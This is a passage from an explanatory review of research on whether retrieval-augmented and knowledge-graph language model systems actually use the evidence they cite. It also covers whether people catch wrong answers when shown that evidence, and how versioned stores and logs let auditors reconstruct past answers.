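Citations moved like this for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan can't say whether the lower rate comes from the type of text or the longer answers.

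They also checked what the model cited when nobody had added any words. Another version of the test shows why this control matters. When they altered passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence, the new answer cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time. The model had cited all of them before the change, so the high rate does not show that the alterations caused the citations.

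"One citation in seven" is best read as the share of citations that a few copied words can move, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, since the model may have used the Ledger article the first time. The test would also miss any case where the model answers from memory and chooses a fitting passage by its meaning.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that there is also a more innocent explanation. The altered passage contains words from the claim, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, so the model may have cited it while trying, clumsily, to follow that instruction. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

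R-Search, one of the trained search agents, even moved its citations 3 percentage points more often than the original model on the web-based questions. Its training rewarded correct answers and useful search steps but did not reward citing the right passage.

Both studies retrieved their passages with BM25, a word search, though Wallat and colleagues also used a reranker. A reader could therefore have worked out why the word search returned each passage without knowing whether the model used it.

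### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas moving citations tests a model from the outside. They gave the model simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and told it to cite the document only if it had used it.

The model received each question twice, once with a document containing the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a document containing an unrelated fact of the same form. After the word "Kampala", the model tended to open a citation bracket when the document was relevant and to write a full stop when it was not.

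The researchers then used activation patching, which copies the model's internal values at one point from one run into the other. If the copied values matter for citing, the model's preference shifts. They scored the shift like this:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how strongly the model favours a bracket over a full stop. Suppose this value is +4 in the relevant run, −4 in the irrelevant run and 0 after the patch. The score is then (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference between the two runs.

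Changing the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name in the question when the same name appears in the document, and that this mark later makes the model more likely to cite.

The researchers had expected the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", to be central if citing depended on using the document, but it was not among the most decisive points. They conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names and can run alongside the process that produces the answer.

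No single component controlled citing. Disrupting one component in the middle of the network removed more than 60% of the citing, but repairing one component typically restored only 10% to 30%. Strengthening a group of components by 20% recovered over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening another group removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4% and the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. The rise in correct answers suggests that the components do more than attach citations, which weakens the case for two separate processes.

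The design also leaves a gap because the irrelevant documents changed the country and the capital together. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would better test whether a matching name is enough. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how far answering and citing overlap. Their evidence comes from one small model from 2024 and mostly from one-sentence documents.

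If larger models cite similarly, readable stores may offer little protection. Knowledge graphs and wikis organise their contents by name, so the evidence for a question about Uganda will nearly always contain the word "Uganda", whether or not the model uses the fact beside it.

### False statements in a clinical graph

Another way to test whether a model uses its evidence is to put something false in the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Ahmed and colleagues did this with HEG-TKG, the clinical graph whose citations they had also audited, by inserting 15 false statements, five for each pair of diseases. Some swapped the antibodies involved in two diseases, and others reversed the ages at which patients with two forms of muscular dystrophy lose the ability to walk.

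| What the answer did | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed correct | 12 |
| Mixed the false statement with correct knowledge | 1 |
| Repeated the false statement | 2 |

Both complete failures concerned treatment. One answer said corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where they are standard care. The other recommended them as the first treatment for Guillain-Barré syndrome and called the treatment that works ineffective. With only 15 cases, the underlying rate of resistance could be from about 55% to 93%.

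Ahmed and colleagues credit the model's training for the 12 correct answers. This protection is clearly good for patients, but it complicates checking, because someone who opened the graph to learn why the system had answered as it did would find a statement that contradicts the answer. Although the graph was readable, it didn't determine what the model wrote in those cases.

The same resistance would do harm if the graph were right and the model's training were out of date, for example after a change in treatment guidelines. An experiment that inserted true but recent facts would show how often the model resists correct updates. By contrast, the original RAG system's accuracy fell sharply when its Wikipedia index came from the wrong year, which suggests that its answers largely followed its store.

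Two features of the HEG-TKG test make the 12 cases harder to interpret. The model was told to add its own clinical knowledge, so the result doesn't show what it would do if told to use only the graph. The system also supplied many other links for each scenario. If some of them still stated the correct fact, the model could have rejected the false statement by relying on those links rather than on its training.

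Ahmed and colleagues count all 15 errors as detectable because a reader can trace each claim to its source. Tracing works only if the reader opens the original paper, since the two false answers would match the graph. The researchers don't report any clinicians trying to find the errors this way.

They also write that text-based retrieval offers neither resistance nor traceability. But they attribute the resistance to GPT-4.1's training, and GPT-4.1 also wrote the answers based on text passages.

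### Finding the text that reproduces an answer

Someone checking an answer usually wants to know which parts of the evidence were enough to produce it. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) describe BLIP, a system they built to find those parts. They work with journalists who extract officers' names from police use-of-force records. The project covers more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages, and the journalists often have to review whole documents to verify an answer.

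Let T be the full text, Q the question and A the answer that the model gives from T. Lin and colleagues define two properties for a selection P of sentences from T:

- P is **verifiable** if the same model, given only P and Q, returns an answer equivalent to A.
- P is **minimal** if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer.

When two answers differ in wording, such as "2012" and "year 2012", a language model classifies them as equivalent or not. In a test on 2,000 labelled pairs, models classified about 94% correctly.

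A text of n sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections, so trying them all is impractical. Even deleting one sentence at a time from a text of about 9,000 tokens took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP therefore starts with a rough search and refines the result.

For example, a file has three blocks of two sentences each. When given the whole file and asked "How many days of leave can Dana carry over?", the model answers "three".

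| Block | Sentences |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1. Dana joined in 2019. 2. Dana works in Leeds. |
| B | 3. The canteen closes at two. 4. Parking is free on Fridays. |
| C | 5. Leeds staff may carry over three days. 6. London staff may carry over five days. |

In the pruning phase, BLIP ranks the blocks by their similarity to the question and answer together, then adds them in that order until the model gives the original answer again. In the refining phase, it tries deleting each remaining sentence, starting from the end.

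| Phase | Sentences the model receives | Answer | What BLIP does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prune | 5, 6 | Cannot tell | Adds block A |
| Prune | 1, 2, 5, 6 | Three | Stops adding blocks |
| Refine | 1, 2, 5 | Three | Deletes 6 |
| Refine | 1, 2 | Cannot tell | Keeps 5 |
| Refine | 1, 5 | Cannot tell | Keeps 2 |
| Refine | 2, 5 | Three | Deletes 1 |

BLIP repeats the deletions until a full pass removes nothing. In this example, it leaves "Dana works in Leeds" and "Leeds staff may carry over three days", the two sentences a checker needs to read.

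BLIP uses 20 blocks for real documents. If adding blocks one by one takes too long, it switches to a binary search. It deletes sentences from longer selections in groups of one, two, four and so on. Its recommended version reduced the text to between 3% and 11% of its original length. The search cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question from the full text.

### Similar passages often don't reproduce the answer

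Lin and colleagues compared BLIP with two methods that need less compute to find the evidence behind an answer. One selects the sentences whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The other prompts a model with the question, answer and text to identify the supporting sentences. They used five collections of 500 questions each, covering scientific papers, Wikipedia, contracts and medical texts.

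| Method of choosing sentences | Selections that reproduced the answer, across the five collections |
| --- | --- |
| Embeddings, 1% of the text | 9–23% |
| Embeddings, 5% of the text | 24–46% |
| Embeddings, 10% of the text | 49–78% |
| Named by GPT-4o | 65–79% |
| Named by GPT-4o-mini | 59–71% |
| Named by Gemini 2 Flash | 37–68% |

BLIP's selections always reproduced the answer because BLIP keeps only selections that do. When models named their own evidence, even GPT-4o, the best of the three, chose sentences that failed to reproduce the answer about a quarter of the time. A model's own list of its evidence is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether those sentences reproduce the answer, though newer models may do better.

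The lowest embedding scores are partly unfair. The medical texts averaged about 900 tokens, so 1% of a text is about nine tokens, often less than a sentence.

The embedding results also don't measure how often vector-based RAG fails, because Lin and colleagues gave the model a whole document and then looked for the parts that mattered. In ordinary RAG, the model sees only the retrieved chunks, so together they should reproduce its answer. The table shows that a high similarity score is weak evidence that a particular sentence was enough to produce the answer.

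Tables allowed a stricter test, because the researchers knew which rows each answer required. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of questions. GPT-4o did so for 62% to 79%, and embedding search for 32% to 68%, even when it returned the right number of rows. Tables are about as readable as a store can be, but that didn't make the models reliable at naming the rows behind an answer.

### What a reproduced answer doesn't prove

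The sentences that are enough for the model to produce an answer may not be enough for a person to check it. Suppose the model had answered "three" from sentence 5 alone, because three was the only number left. BLIP would have deleted "Dana works in Leeds", and the reader couldn't have known that the rule applied to Dana.

The text can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Lin and colleagues describe a question about a paper's publication year. One selection that reproduced the answer was an entry in that paper's reference list for a different paper from the same year. BLIP can search for several minimal selections, but a person still has to judge which ones support the answer.

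Calculations cause a similar problem. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so a model given only the number 3 will return the same average. Selecting only the 3 as evidence is verifiable and minimal, but it doesn't explain how the model got its answer from all five numbers.

Memory is a more general problem. A model that already knows the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" whatever text it receives, so the search could end with an irrelevant sentence. A checker can test for this by asking the same question with no text. Ming and colleagues' model answered more than half of one set of questions correctly this way, so the test is worth running for common facts.

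Even a good selection of passages doesn't prove that the model relied on them the first time. If a police file names an officer in both an incident summary and a court report, either passage may reproduce the answer, and the model could have used one, the other or both. Removing one from the full file wouldn't show which it used, because the other would still be there. BLIP shows which passages were sufficient for the answer, but not whether they affected it, which is the concern of the causal condition in Wallat and colleagues' definition.

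Even an exact quotation doesn't prove that the model used the quoted passage to reach its answer. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for fields such as aircraft maintenance. Once the model opens a quotation, the program blocks every word that departs from the retrieved text. This almost eliminates invented quotations, but a model could still choose an answer from memory and then quote a passage that agrees with it.

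All of these tests work on text from either kind of store. BLIP needs only a text, a question and the model, so a developer could run it on retrieved chunks, wiki pages or graph links written out as sentences.

For now, evidence use is easier to test in a system that searches a vector index once than in an agent that browses a wiki. A compiled wiki may repeat a fact on several pages, so removing the page the model used might not change the answer. Agents that browse files or wikis also make several model calls, and each result affects where they look next. BLIP covers only a single call, and Lin and colleagues leave longer processes to future work.

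## Do people check better when the evidence is explicit?

BLIP can find the sentences behind an answer, but a person still has to read them, notice any error and act on it. If an assistant answers "five days" and displays both leave rules, the employee benefits only if they read the 2026 rule and reject the answer. Tests of retrieval and citations can't show whether people do this.

Researchers have measured four different outcomes:

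- how checkable an answer feels, usually on a rating scale;
- how long a check takes;
- how many wrong answers people catch;
- whether people behave differently, for example by correcting a text they would otherwise have accepted.

An interface can feel clear and save time even though its users miss more errors. When judging whether readable stores make answers easier to check, the number of wrong answers people catch matters most. Researchers call accepting a wrong AI answer overreliance.

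### Evidence that people find useful

Lin and colleagues asked eight people to judge answers about four documents: a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial filing. Participants sometimes saw the few sentences BLIP had selected, sometimes the passages with the most similar embeddings (up to 5% of the document or 500 tokens), and sometimes only the document.

Participants rated BLIP's sentences 4.75 for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the similar passages 3.1. They thought BLIP had selected the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the similar passages. One person complained that the similar passages looked "more like a search result than provenance".

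When the evidence was missing or inadequate, participants often searched the document for keywords. They typically ran about two searches and skimmed 18 matches. One participant said that evidence felt more trustworthy when it contained keywords from the question and answer. The outdated leave rule would pass that test, since it contains "carry over" and "five days".

BLIP's lowest rating, 4.1, was for the police report. In one case, the selected text listed a reporting officer as "involved" without making clear whether that officer had used force.

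This comparison doesn't show that readable stores are easier to check than vector indices, because both kinds of evidence were text from the same document and BLIP's recommended version ranks text by embeddings. Participants rated usefulness, as the neurologists did with the clinical graph, so the scores don't measure how many wrong answers the participants would have caught.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested whether explanations change which answer people trust. They showed 21 online workers pairs of answers to the same question, one good and one poor. The workers said which they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 cases before seeing the explanations and 165 of 300 after.

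The explanations came in three forms, each used in 100 cases. Links from individual statements to their sources moved 27 choices from the poor answer to the good one. A list of supporting passages moved 23, and a note about what the answer covered or left out moved 19. Each form had its own set of questions, so these differences may have little to do with the form of explanation.

The result is encouraging, but the explanations made the choice easy. Some poor answers were labelled as having "no traceable origin". A worker could follow that label without reading any evidence, and a real system could only provide it if it had already identified the poor answers. Even with this help, the workers did not prefer the better answer in 45% of cases. Their comments suggest this was because some liked an answer that was clearer or gave practical advice, and some thought sources didn't matter for questions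 of opinion.

Six of the 21 workers completed every set of questions, so they supplied 180 of the 300 judgements. The study had no control group that chose twice without seeing explanations, so it can't show how often people change their minds simply because they are asked again. Some poor answers were also incomplete rather than false, so the study measures which of two answers people prefer, not how often they detect a wrong one.

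### How long a check takes

Comparing a claim with its source takes longer when the two use different words. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) timed 31 people as they decided whether cited sources fully supported single sentences. The sentences came from seven systems, ranging from those that joined quotations together to those that wrote freely.

Direct quotations were the quickest to check. Paraphrases of the same information took over 40% longer. GPT-4 wrote some sentences without retrieving anything, and a Google service then added citations. Those sentences were the slowest to check, taking about three times as long as quotations.

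Part of the delay may come from the number of sources to read, since those slow sentences averaged 3.14 citations each and the quotations averaged 1.19. But Google Gemini's sentences had one citation each and still took longer than any of the answers the researchers built from quotations, so wording or the choice of source must matter too.

People also found the freer answers more useful, although those answers had worse citations. The cited sources fully supported only 43.4% of the sentences from GPT-4 with added citations, and 15.0% of Gemini's. Those systems date from 2024, and current ones may cite much better. The effort of reading a paraphrase depends more on the reader than on the system, so it has probably changed less.

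The extra time needed to check a paraphrase could count against a compiled wiki, whose pages paraphrase their sources. Suppose a quotation takes one minute to check and a paraphrase takes 1.4 minutes. If an answer quotes a chunk, the reader can compare it with the source in one minute. If an answer quotes a wiki page, the reader needs one minute to compare the answer with the page and another 1.4 minutes to compare the page with its source.

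On the other hand, a page that gathers facts from several documents may save readers time looking for them. Worledge and colleagues didn't measure this, because they gave their annotators the relevant passages with each sentence. They also recorded how quickly people reached a verdict, but had no answer key to check whether the verdict was right.

### A faster check that catches fewer errors

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), the study with an answer key, found that colour highlighting made people faster but worse at catching errors. Models highlighted the key facts in a question and the same facts in the answer, so that readers could match them by colour. The questions were arithmetic problems and reading comprehension tests.

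The researchers recruited 63 students and randomly assigned each to see answers either with or without highlights. Each student judged ten answers, with at most two minutes for each. Half the answers in the pool were wrong.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correct | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

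With highlights, the students did little better than guessing on the wrong answers. If the two groups were about the same size, the spread of the scores makes it unlikely that this drop was due to chance, but the small gain on correct answers could easily have been.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are right more often than wrong, and estimate that highlights would still improve people's accuracy overall. This can be true while overreliance gets worse. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and people judge them at the rates in the table:

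| | With highlights | Without highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers rejected | 140 | 191 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 28 |
| Total mistakes | 185 | 219 |

People would make fewer mistakes in total, but they would accept 17 more wrong answers. That would be a bad tradeoff for someone using an assistant to look up a medical dose.

The highlights linked answers to facts in the question, not to retrieved documents. In the reading tests, though, the question included the passage that the answer relied on, so the highlights worked much like citations. Students could quickly confirm that a number in the answer came from the passage, but the highlights didn't show whether the model had used the right number or reasoned correctly from it. The students may have taken the match as a sign that the model had done both.

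Links to sources may carry less of this risk. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2025. In the first, by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources they could verify reduced their reliance on the incorrect ones. In the second, by Bo and colleagues, marking uncertain words and withholding the direct answer each reduced overreliance. But these interventions often took extra time and did not reliably help people decide when to trust the model.

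### Less trust, but no more editing

PaperTrail makes evidence much more explicit than ordinary citations do. It splits the answer and its source papers into single claims and matches them, then marks claims in the answer that no paper supports and relevant claims in the papers that the answer omits. The ordinary interface in the study showed the source text when a user clicked on a sentence.

Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two drafts of about 300 words written by a language model, one in each interface. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. One aim was to test whether people would change more of the text when they could see which claims were weak.

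| Average | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 |

The researchers trusted the model less (p = 0.015) but kept about as much of its text. Usability also fell (p = 0.026). The other differences could be due to chance.

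However, the measure of reliance can't show whether they caught errors. It compares the words in the draft with those in the edited version, leaving out common words such as "the":

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

Suppose a draft has 200 counted words, including one wrong figure. Someone who corrects only that figure scores 1 − 1/200 = 0.995, almost the same as someone who changes nothing, while someone who deletes 50 accurate words scores 0.75. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people make a few important corrections without noticeably changing the average score.

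Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess the quality of the edited texts, so it is unclear whether unsupported claims remained. They suggest that some participants may have left text unedited because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of any problem.

More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, the four papers were 11 to 16 pages long, and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another asked the system questions to verify its claims but made no edits. A third assumed the answers were close enough and didn't read the papers.

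An office worker checking an assistant's answer is often in the same position. The study may understate the problem because it excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who had rushed through the tasks without interacting with the evidence. Excluding them makes sense in a test of how the interface works, but people like them will also use real systems.

PaperTrail's warnings could also be wrong. In tests on two collections, it extracted 62% and 88% of the reference claims. A user who sees "unsupported" can't easily tell whether the model invented the claim or PaperTrail failed to find its source. If checking such a warning takes several minutes and often reveals nothing, users will be tempted to ignore it.

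### The false assurance of a visible graph

Knowledge graphs offer more to inspect than a list of citations, and some people take that as a sign of accuracy. Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* using LinkQ, a program that turns a question into a graph query. LinkQ displays the query as code and as a diagram, lists the items in it, such as people or films, and shows which step it is carrying out.

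Fourteen practitioners who had worked with knowledge graphs and language models used LinkQ while thinking aloud. The researchers included some questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong, warned everyone that it made mistakes, and put caution icons beside text that might be unreliable.

Some participants still found reasons to believe wrong answers. One got an answer from LinkQ that *Gladiator* had won the Academy Award for best picture in 2023. The participant thought the film was older but suggested that its recent sequel might explain the date. When LinkQ wrongly returned no security vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, another participant reasoned that a well-supported product probably had none.

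Li and colleagues suspect that the diagram of the program's progress, which was also the participants' favourite feature, contributed most to this confidence. The diagram showed that LinkQ was searching the graph and writing a query, but LinkQ could do both and still choose the wrong film.

Expertise changed what people checked, but it did not always protect them from wrong answers. Participants with little graph experience never inspected a query before running it. Those who knew graphs well studied the queries and tended to believe the answer if the query looked like one they would have written. One was certain of an answer before running the query. But a sensible query can still fail because the graph lacks the relevant fact.

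The queries in LinkQ were open to everyone, but only some participants could read them, which weakens the argument that people can repeat and understand the steps of a readable search. The others found a link to a web page or a plain description of each item more useful. All 14 participants preferred to read the results in a table rather than a graph.

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave five graduate students a chatbot that answered from FoodAtlas, a graph of foods, chemicals and diseases drawn from over 155,000 scientific papers. Beside each answer, one table showed how the chatbot had matched names to items in the graph, and another listed the facts it had retrieved, but the tables had their own problems.

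The researchers planted errors for the students to find. Their program sometimes matched a name to the wrong item, reversed the meaning of "positively" and "negatively correlated", and mixed up the answers to the smaller questions it had asked. The students knew that answers might contain mistakes.

They tended to read the answer first and then look for table rows that agreed with it. One stopped after finding a couple of matching entries. Another relied on the table because "that's all we have to believe". Some assumed that rows near the top were more relevant, although the rows weren't ordered by relevance.

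Comparing an answer with the table is a weak check when the answer came from that table, because a wrong fact will match too. The students would have had to question the row itself, for example by checking that the program had searched for the right disease. The planted errors appeared at random and were mixed with the system's ordinary errors, so the study has no detection rate.

### Seeing the evidence before the answer

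Lee and colleagues responded by putting the evidence before the answer. Their redesigned interface, VArify, first shows a short summary of the retrieved facts and a graph of how they connect. The answer appears only after the user ticks a box confirming that they have reviewed the evidence. The user can also correct a mismatched name, remove irrelevant facts and have the model answer again.

Six people with food-science training tried it. One reported looking for answers in the graph before ticking the box. Another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. Ticking the box doesn't prove that a person has read anything.

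The most successful check concerned selection. A participant wondered why a question about heart disease had returned so few foods, and found that the program had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. After choosing "heart diseases" instead, the participant received much more relevant evidence. The visible search step let the participant find and fix the cause of the gap, as supporters of readable stores expect.

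The same participant doubted a link in the graph stating that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The source excerpt said that researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries for an experiment, so the graph had wrongly recorded a treatment as an ingredient. The graph made the claim easy to see, but the participant needed the excerpt to find out that it was wrong. A vector index of the papers could have returned that excerpt directly.

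Both discoveries began with something the participant already knew about food or disease. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if a fact is missing from the retrieved evidence and the user has never heard of it, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. For example, an employee who has never heard of the 2026 leave rule could not tell from the screen that the evidence omits it.

The opening summary poses another risk because a language model writes it and may leave out an important fact. The user may then form a first impression from the summary and inspect the graph less carefully. The six sessions had no planted errors or comparison group, so the researchers do not claim that VArify reduces overreliance. They call for a controlled comparison with planted errors.

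### How often people open the sources

Explicit evidence helps people check an answer only if they look at it. In the LinkQ study, seven of the 14 participants verified answers by opening linked entries. To check an answer about the birthplace of the 2019 Wimbledon champion, they opened Novak Djokovic's entry, confirmed that he had won that year and checked where he was born.

Five participants cross-checked answers against related facts. When LinkQ named Fergie as the member of the Black Eyed Peas who appeared in the film *Poseidon*, they looked up the band's members and the film's cast. Four accepted answers without checking them, most often when using a cybersecurity graph whose contents they didn't know well. Some participants did both, checking one answer and accepting another.

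Researchers watched the participants in these studies, who had just heard that the system made mistakes, so people probably open sources less often in ordinary work. PaperTrail's click counts can't be used as a rate either, because one person may click the same source five times, and some clicks may have come from confusion about the interface. None of these studies recorded how often people open sources when nobody has asked them to check.

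That missing figure, how often people check, could matter more than the design of the store. The share of errors people catch is roughly the share of wrong answers they check multiplied by the share of errors they recognise when they do. If people open the sources for 10% of wrong answers and recognise 80% of those errors, they catch 8% of all errors. A store that helped them recognise every error they checked would raise this only to 10%, but persuading them to check twice as many answers would raise it to 16%.

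A readable store might affect both numbers. People may open more sources if each takes less effort to read, or fewer if the visible structure convinces them they don't need to.

### No direct test of the store

None of these seven studies changed only the kind of store and then counted the errors people found.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Measured detection of wrong answers? |
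| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | 8 | Which sentences people saw, if any | No |
| Łajewska and Balog | 21 | Whether answers had explanations | No |
| Worledge and colleagues | 31 | How closely answers followed their sources | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 63 | Whether answers had highlights | Yes |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 26 | Matched claims or ordinary citations | No |
| Li and colleagues (LinkQ) | 14 | Nothing, as everyone used one interface | No |
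| Lee and colleagues (VArify) | 6 | Nothing, as everyone used one interface | No |

To test this directly, researchers would build a vector index and a readable store from the same documents, with the same dates attached to both. Two groups of people would then judge the same answers, some of them wrong, under the same time limit. One group would see the retrieved chunks and the other the wiki pages, table rows or graph links. The researchers would record how many wrong answers each group accepted, how many correct ones it rejected and how long the checking took.

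Having people check identical answers would isolate the effect of the evidence. But in practice, the two kinds of store also lead to different mistakes, so the researchers would need a second experiment in which each system writes its own answers.

The result would probably depend on the kind of error planted. If the search had left out the current leave rule, people who could read and change a query might catch more errors than people who saw only similarity scores. If a wiki page had misreported its source, people reading the original passage would be more likely to catch the error. If the model had added a condition that neither text contained, the store might make no difference, because both groups would make the same comparison.

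## Can an auditor reconstruct and correct past answers?

Suppose an assistant told an employee in March 2026 that staff may carry over five days of leave, and the employee learned in October that the limit was three. An auditor must find out what information the system had in March and why it gave that answer. The auditor can't settle this by reading the current store, because someone may have edited it since March and the company may have switched models.

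### The records an audit needs

The auditor needs five records, and most of them don't come from the store:

| Record | Readable store | Vector index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The store as it stood in March | Available if the store keeps old versions | Available if the operator kept a dated copy of the text and embeddings |
| The question and the search the system ran | Needs a log | Needs a log |
| The items the search returned | Needs a log, or the same search on the March version | Needs a log, or the same search on the March copy |
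| The model version and its instructions | Needs a log | Needs a log |
| The answer | Needs a log | Needs a log |

An ordinary folder of text files holds only the latest text, but an operator can add git, a program for keeping dated versions of files. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Always-On Agents* that nobody can replay a vector index to an earlier point in time. That is true of the index alone, but an operator who saved a dated copy can restore that copy.

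An auditor can use the log to see what the model received, and the store as it was at the time to see what the search could have found but didn't. If the 2026 leave rule was missing from the store in March, someone loaded it too late. If it was there, the search missed it. A reviewer can repeat a search with READ, but this distinguishes the two cases only if the text hasn't changed since March.

An auditor needs a saved copy of the original answer, because rerunning the same model on the same input can produce a different one, and the provider may have withdrawn the version used originally.

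### Finding when an error entered

Now suppose the store is a compiled wiki in git. The log shows that in March the assistant read version 17 of the annual leave page, which gave a limit of five days and cited the 2026 handbook. The handbook says three, and so did version 1 of the page. To find out when the page changed, the auditor checks a version in the middle and halves the range each time:

| Version checked | Limit on the page | The error entered in |
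| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Three days | Versions 10 to 17 |
| 13 | Five days | Versions 10 to 13 |
| 11 | Five days | Version 10 or 11 |
| 10 | Three days | Version 11 |

Four checks are enough for 17 versions, and ten would be enough for about 1,000. Git has a command called bisect that guides this search. The auditor then compares versions 10 and 11:

```
- Staff may carry over three days (Handbook 2026).
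+ Staff may carry over five days (Handbook 2026).
```

The note saved with version 11 shows that the wiki's model made this change while adding a memo about employees posted abroad. The memo allows five days only for those employees, but the model dropped that condition and left the old citation in place.

The auditor now knows the cause and can use the log to find every other answer based on versions 11 to 17. The method is reliable only if the error entered once and stayed. If the page had been wrong, then right, then wrong again, the auditor might find a different change.

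An operator could also keep the chunks of a vector index in git and compare them in the same way. The comparison would show what changed in the text, but not how the change affected the ranking.

### Three systems that keep a history

MOSS, the scholar's database described earlier, logs every call as it happens. Lacasse and colleagues report that these logs make failures easier to diagnose, because a wrong answer can be traced to either a wrong query or a gap in the indexing. They have not yet evaluated MOSS on a benchmark.

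Lacasse and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that a person can reconstruct any answer MOSS has ever given. The system has been in use since May 2025, but its first version had no SQL, and the database was added that autumn. MOSS also grows every day, so an old query may now return different rows. They describe logs and untouched source files, but not dated copies of the database.

Dates inside the database don't fully solve this problem. MOSS includes conversations from as early as October 2024, which it indexed later, so a conversation's date doesn't show whether MOSS could have found it on a given day in 2025. Lacasse and colleagues recognise the difference between when a statement was made and when it was indexed, and they are still working out how to organise the two times.

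Springdrift, a program for running AI agents over long periods, comes closer to keeping all five records. Brady (2026) describes ten stores that only add records, so the program works out the current state by replaying the records in order. An auditor could stop the replay at a date in March to see the state on that date. A separate log records every model call, tool call and safety decision, names the model, and links each step to the request that started it. During a 23-day trial with one operator, this log grew to 24,035 entries.

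Even with complete records, a replay can go wrong. Springdrift gradually lowers its confidence in stored facts:

confidence = c₀ · 2^(−t/h)

Here c₀ is the starting confidence, t is the fact's age in days and h is the half-life, normally 30 days. Confidence that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.4 after 30 days and 0.05 after 120. An auditor who replays the March records with today's date would give old facts much less weight than the agent gave them. The program also merges similar cases and removes some old ones, so the replay has to include those steps.

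Springdrift keeps these logs even though it finds past cases partly with embeddings. Brady presents the trial as an illustration and did not test whether auditors could explain more answers with these logs.

The third system, *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026), saves each scored step of an agent's reasoning as a separate version in git, so a person can restore any step or compare a failed attempt with a successful one line by line. The researchers audited their own experiment by searching the saved history for the test answers, in case the agent had seen them, and found none.

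Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that a plain append-only log with text search could do much of this with less overhead. Git's main advantage is merging two agents' memories. When the researchers inserted five contradictory lessons, git flagged all five, while joining the files flagged none. This worked only when both agents kept one file per topic. If each lesson had its own file, git would accept both sides of a contradiction.

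### Does an auditable memory cost accuracy?

Shekar and colleagues also tested whether the type of memory affected accuracy. A small model solved 500 mathematics problems, with worked solutions to other problems in its memory:

| Memory | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 66.6% |
| Markdown file | 66.8% |
| Git | 65.8% |
| Vector index | 68.2% |
| None, but the most common of five answers | 70.0% |

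Only the last method beat the model without memory by more than chance could explain. Git led by 15 points in an early test on 40 science questions, but by 1 point in a repeat with 98 questions.

Memory raised accuracy when a stored problem was nearly identical to the new one, by 12 to 13.5 points in the smaller model and 22.5 to 28.5 points in the larger one. A stored problem that used the same method with different numbers didn't help either model, so the models seem to have been looking up answers rather than learning methods.

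Shekar and colleagues conclude that git provides an audit trail without reducing accuracy. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, since git's true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 2.4. The problems also tested reasoning, so the choice of store could matter much more for a question whose answer has to come from the store, such as one about a leave rule.

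### How little research covers auditing

Systems like these three are unusual. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and recorded which operations each one covered:

| Operation | Works |
| --- | --- |
| Retrieving information | 269 |
| Auditing its use | 88 |
| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Rolling back to an earlier state | 27 |

One work can count in several rows. Most of their searches were for work on subjects such as deletion and rollback, so the real imbalance may be larger. None of the works reported how often a system recovered from corrupted memory or what resources recovery took.

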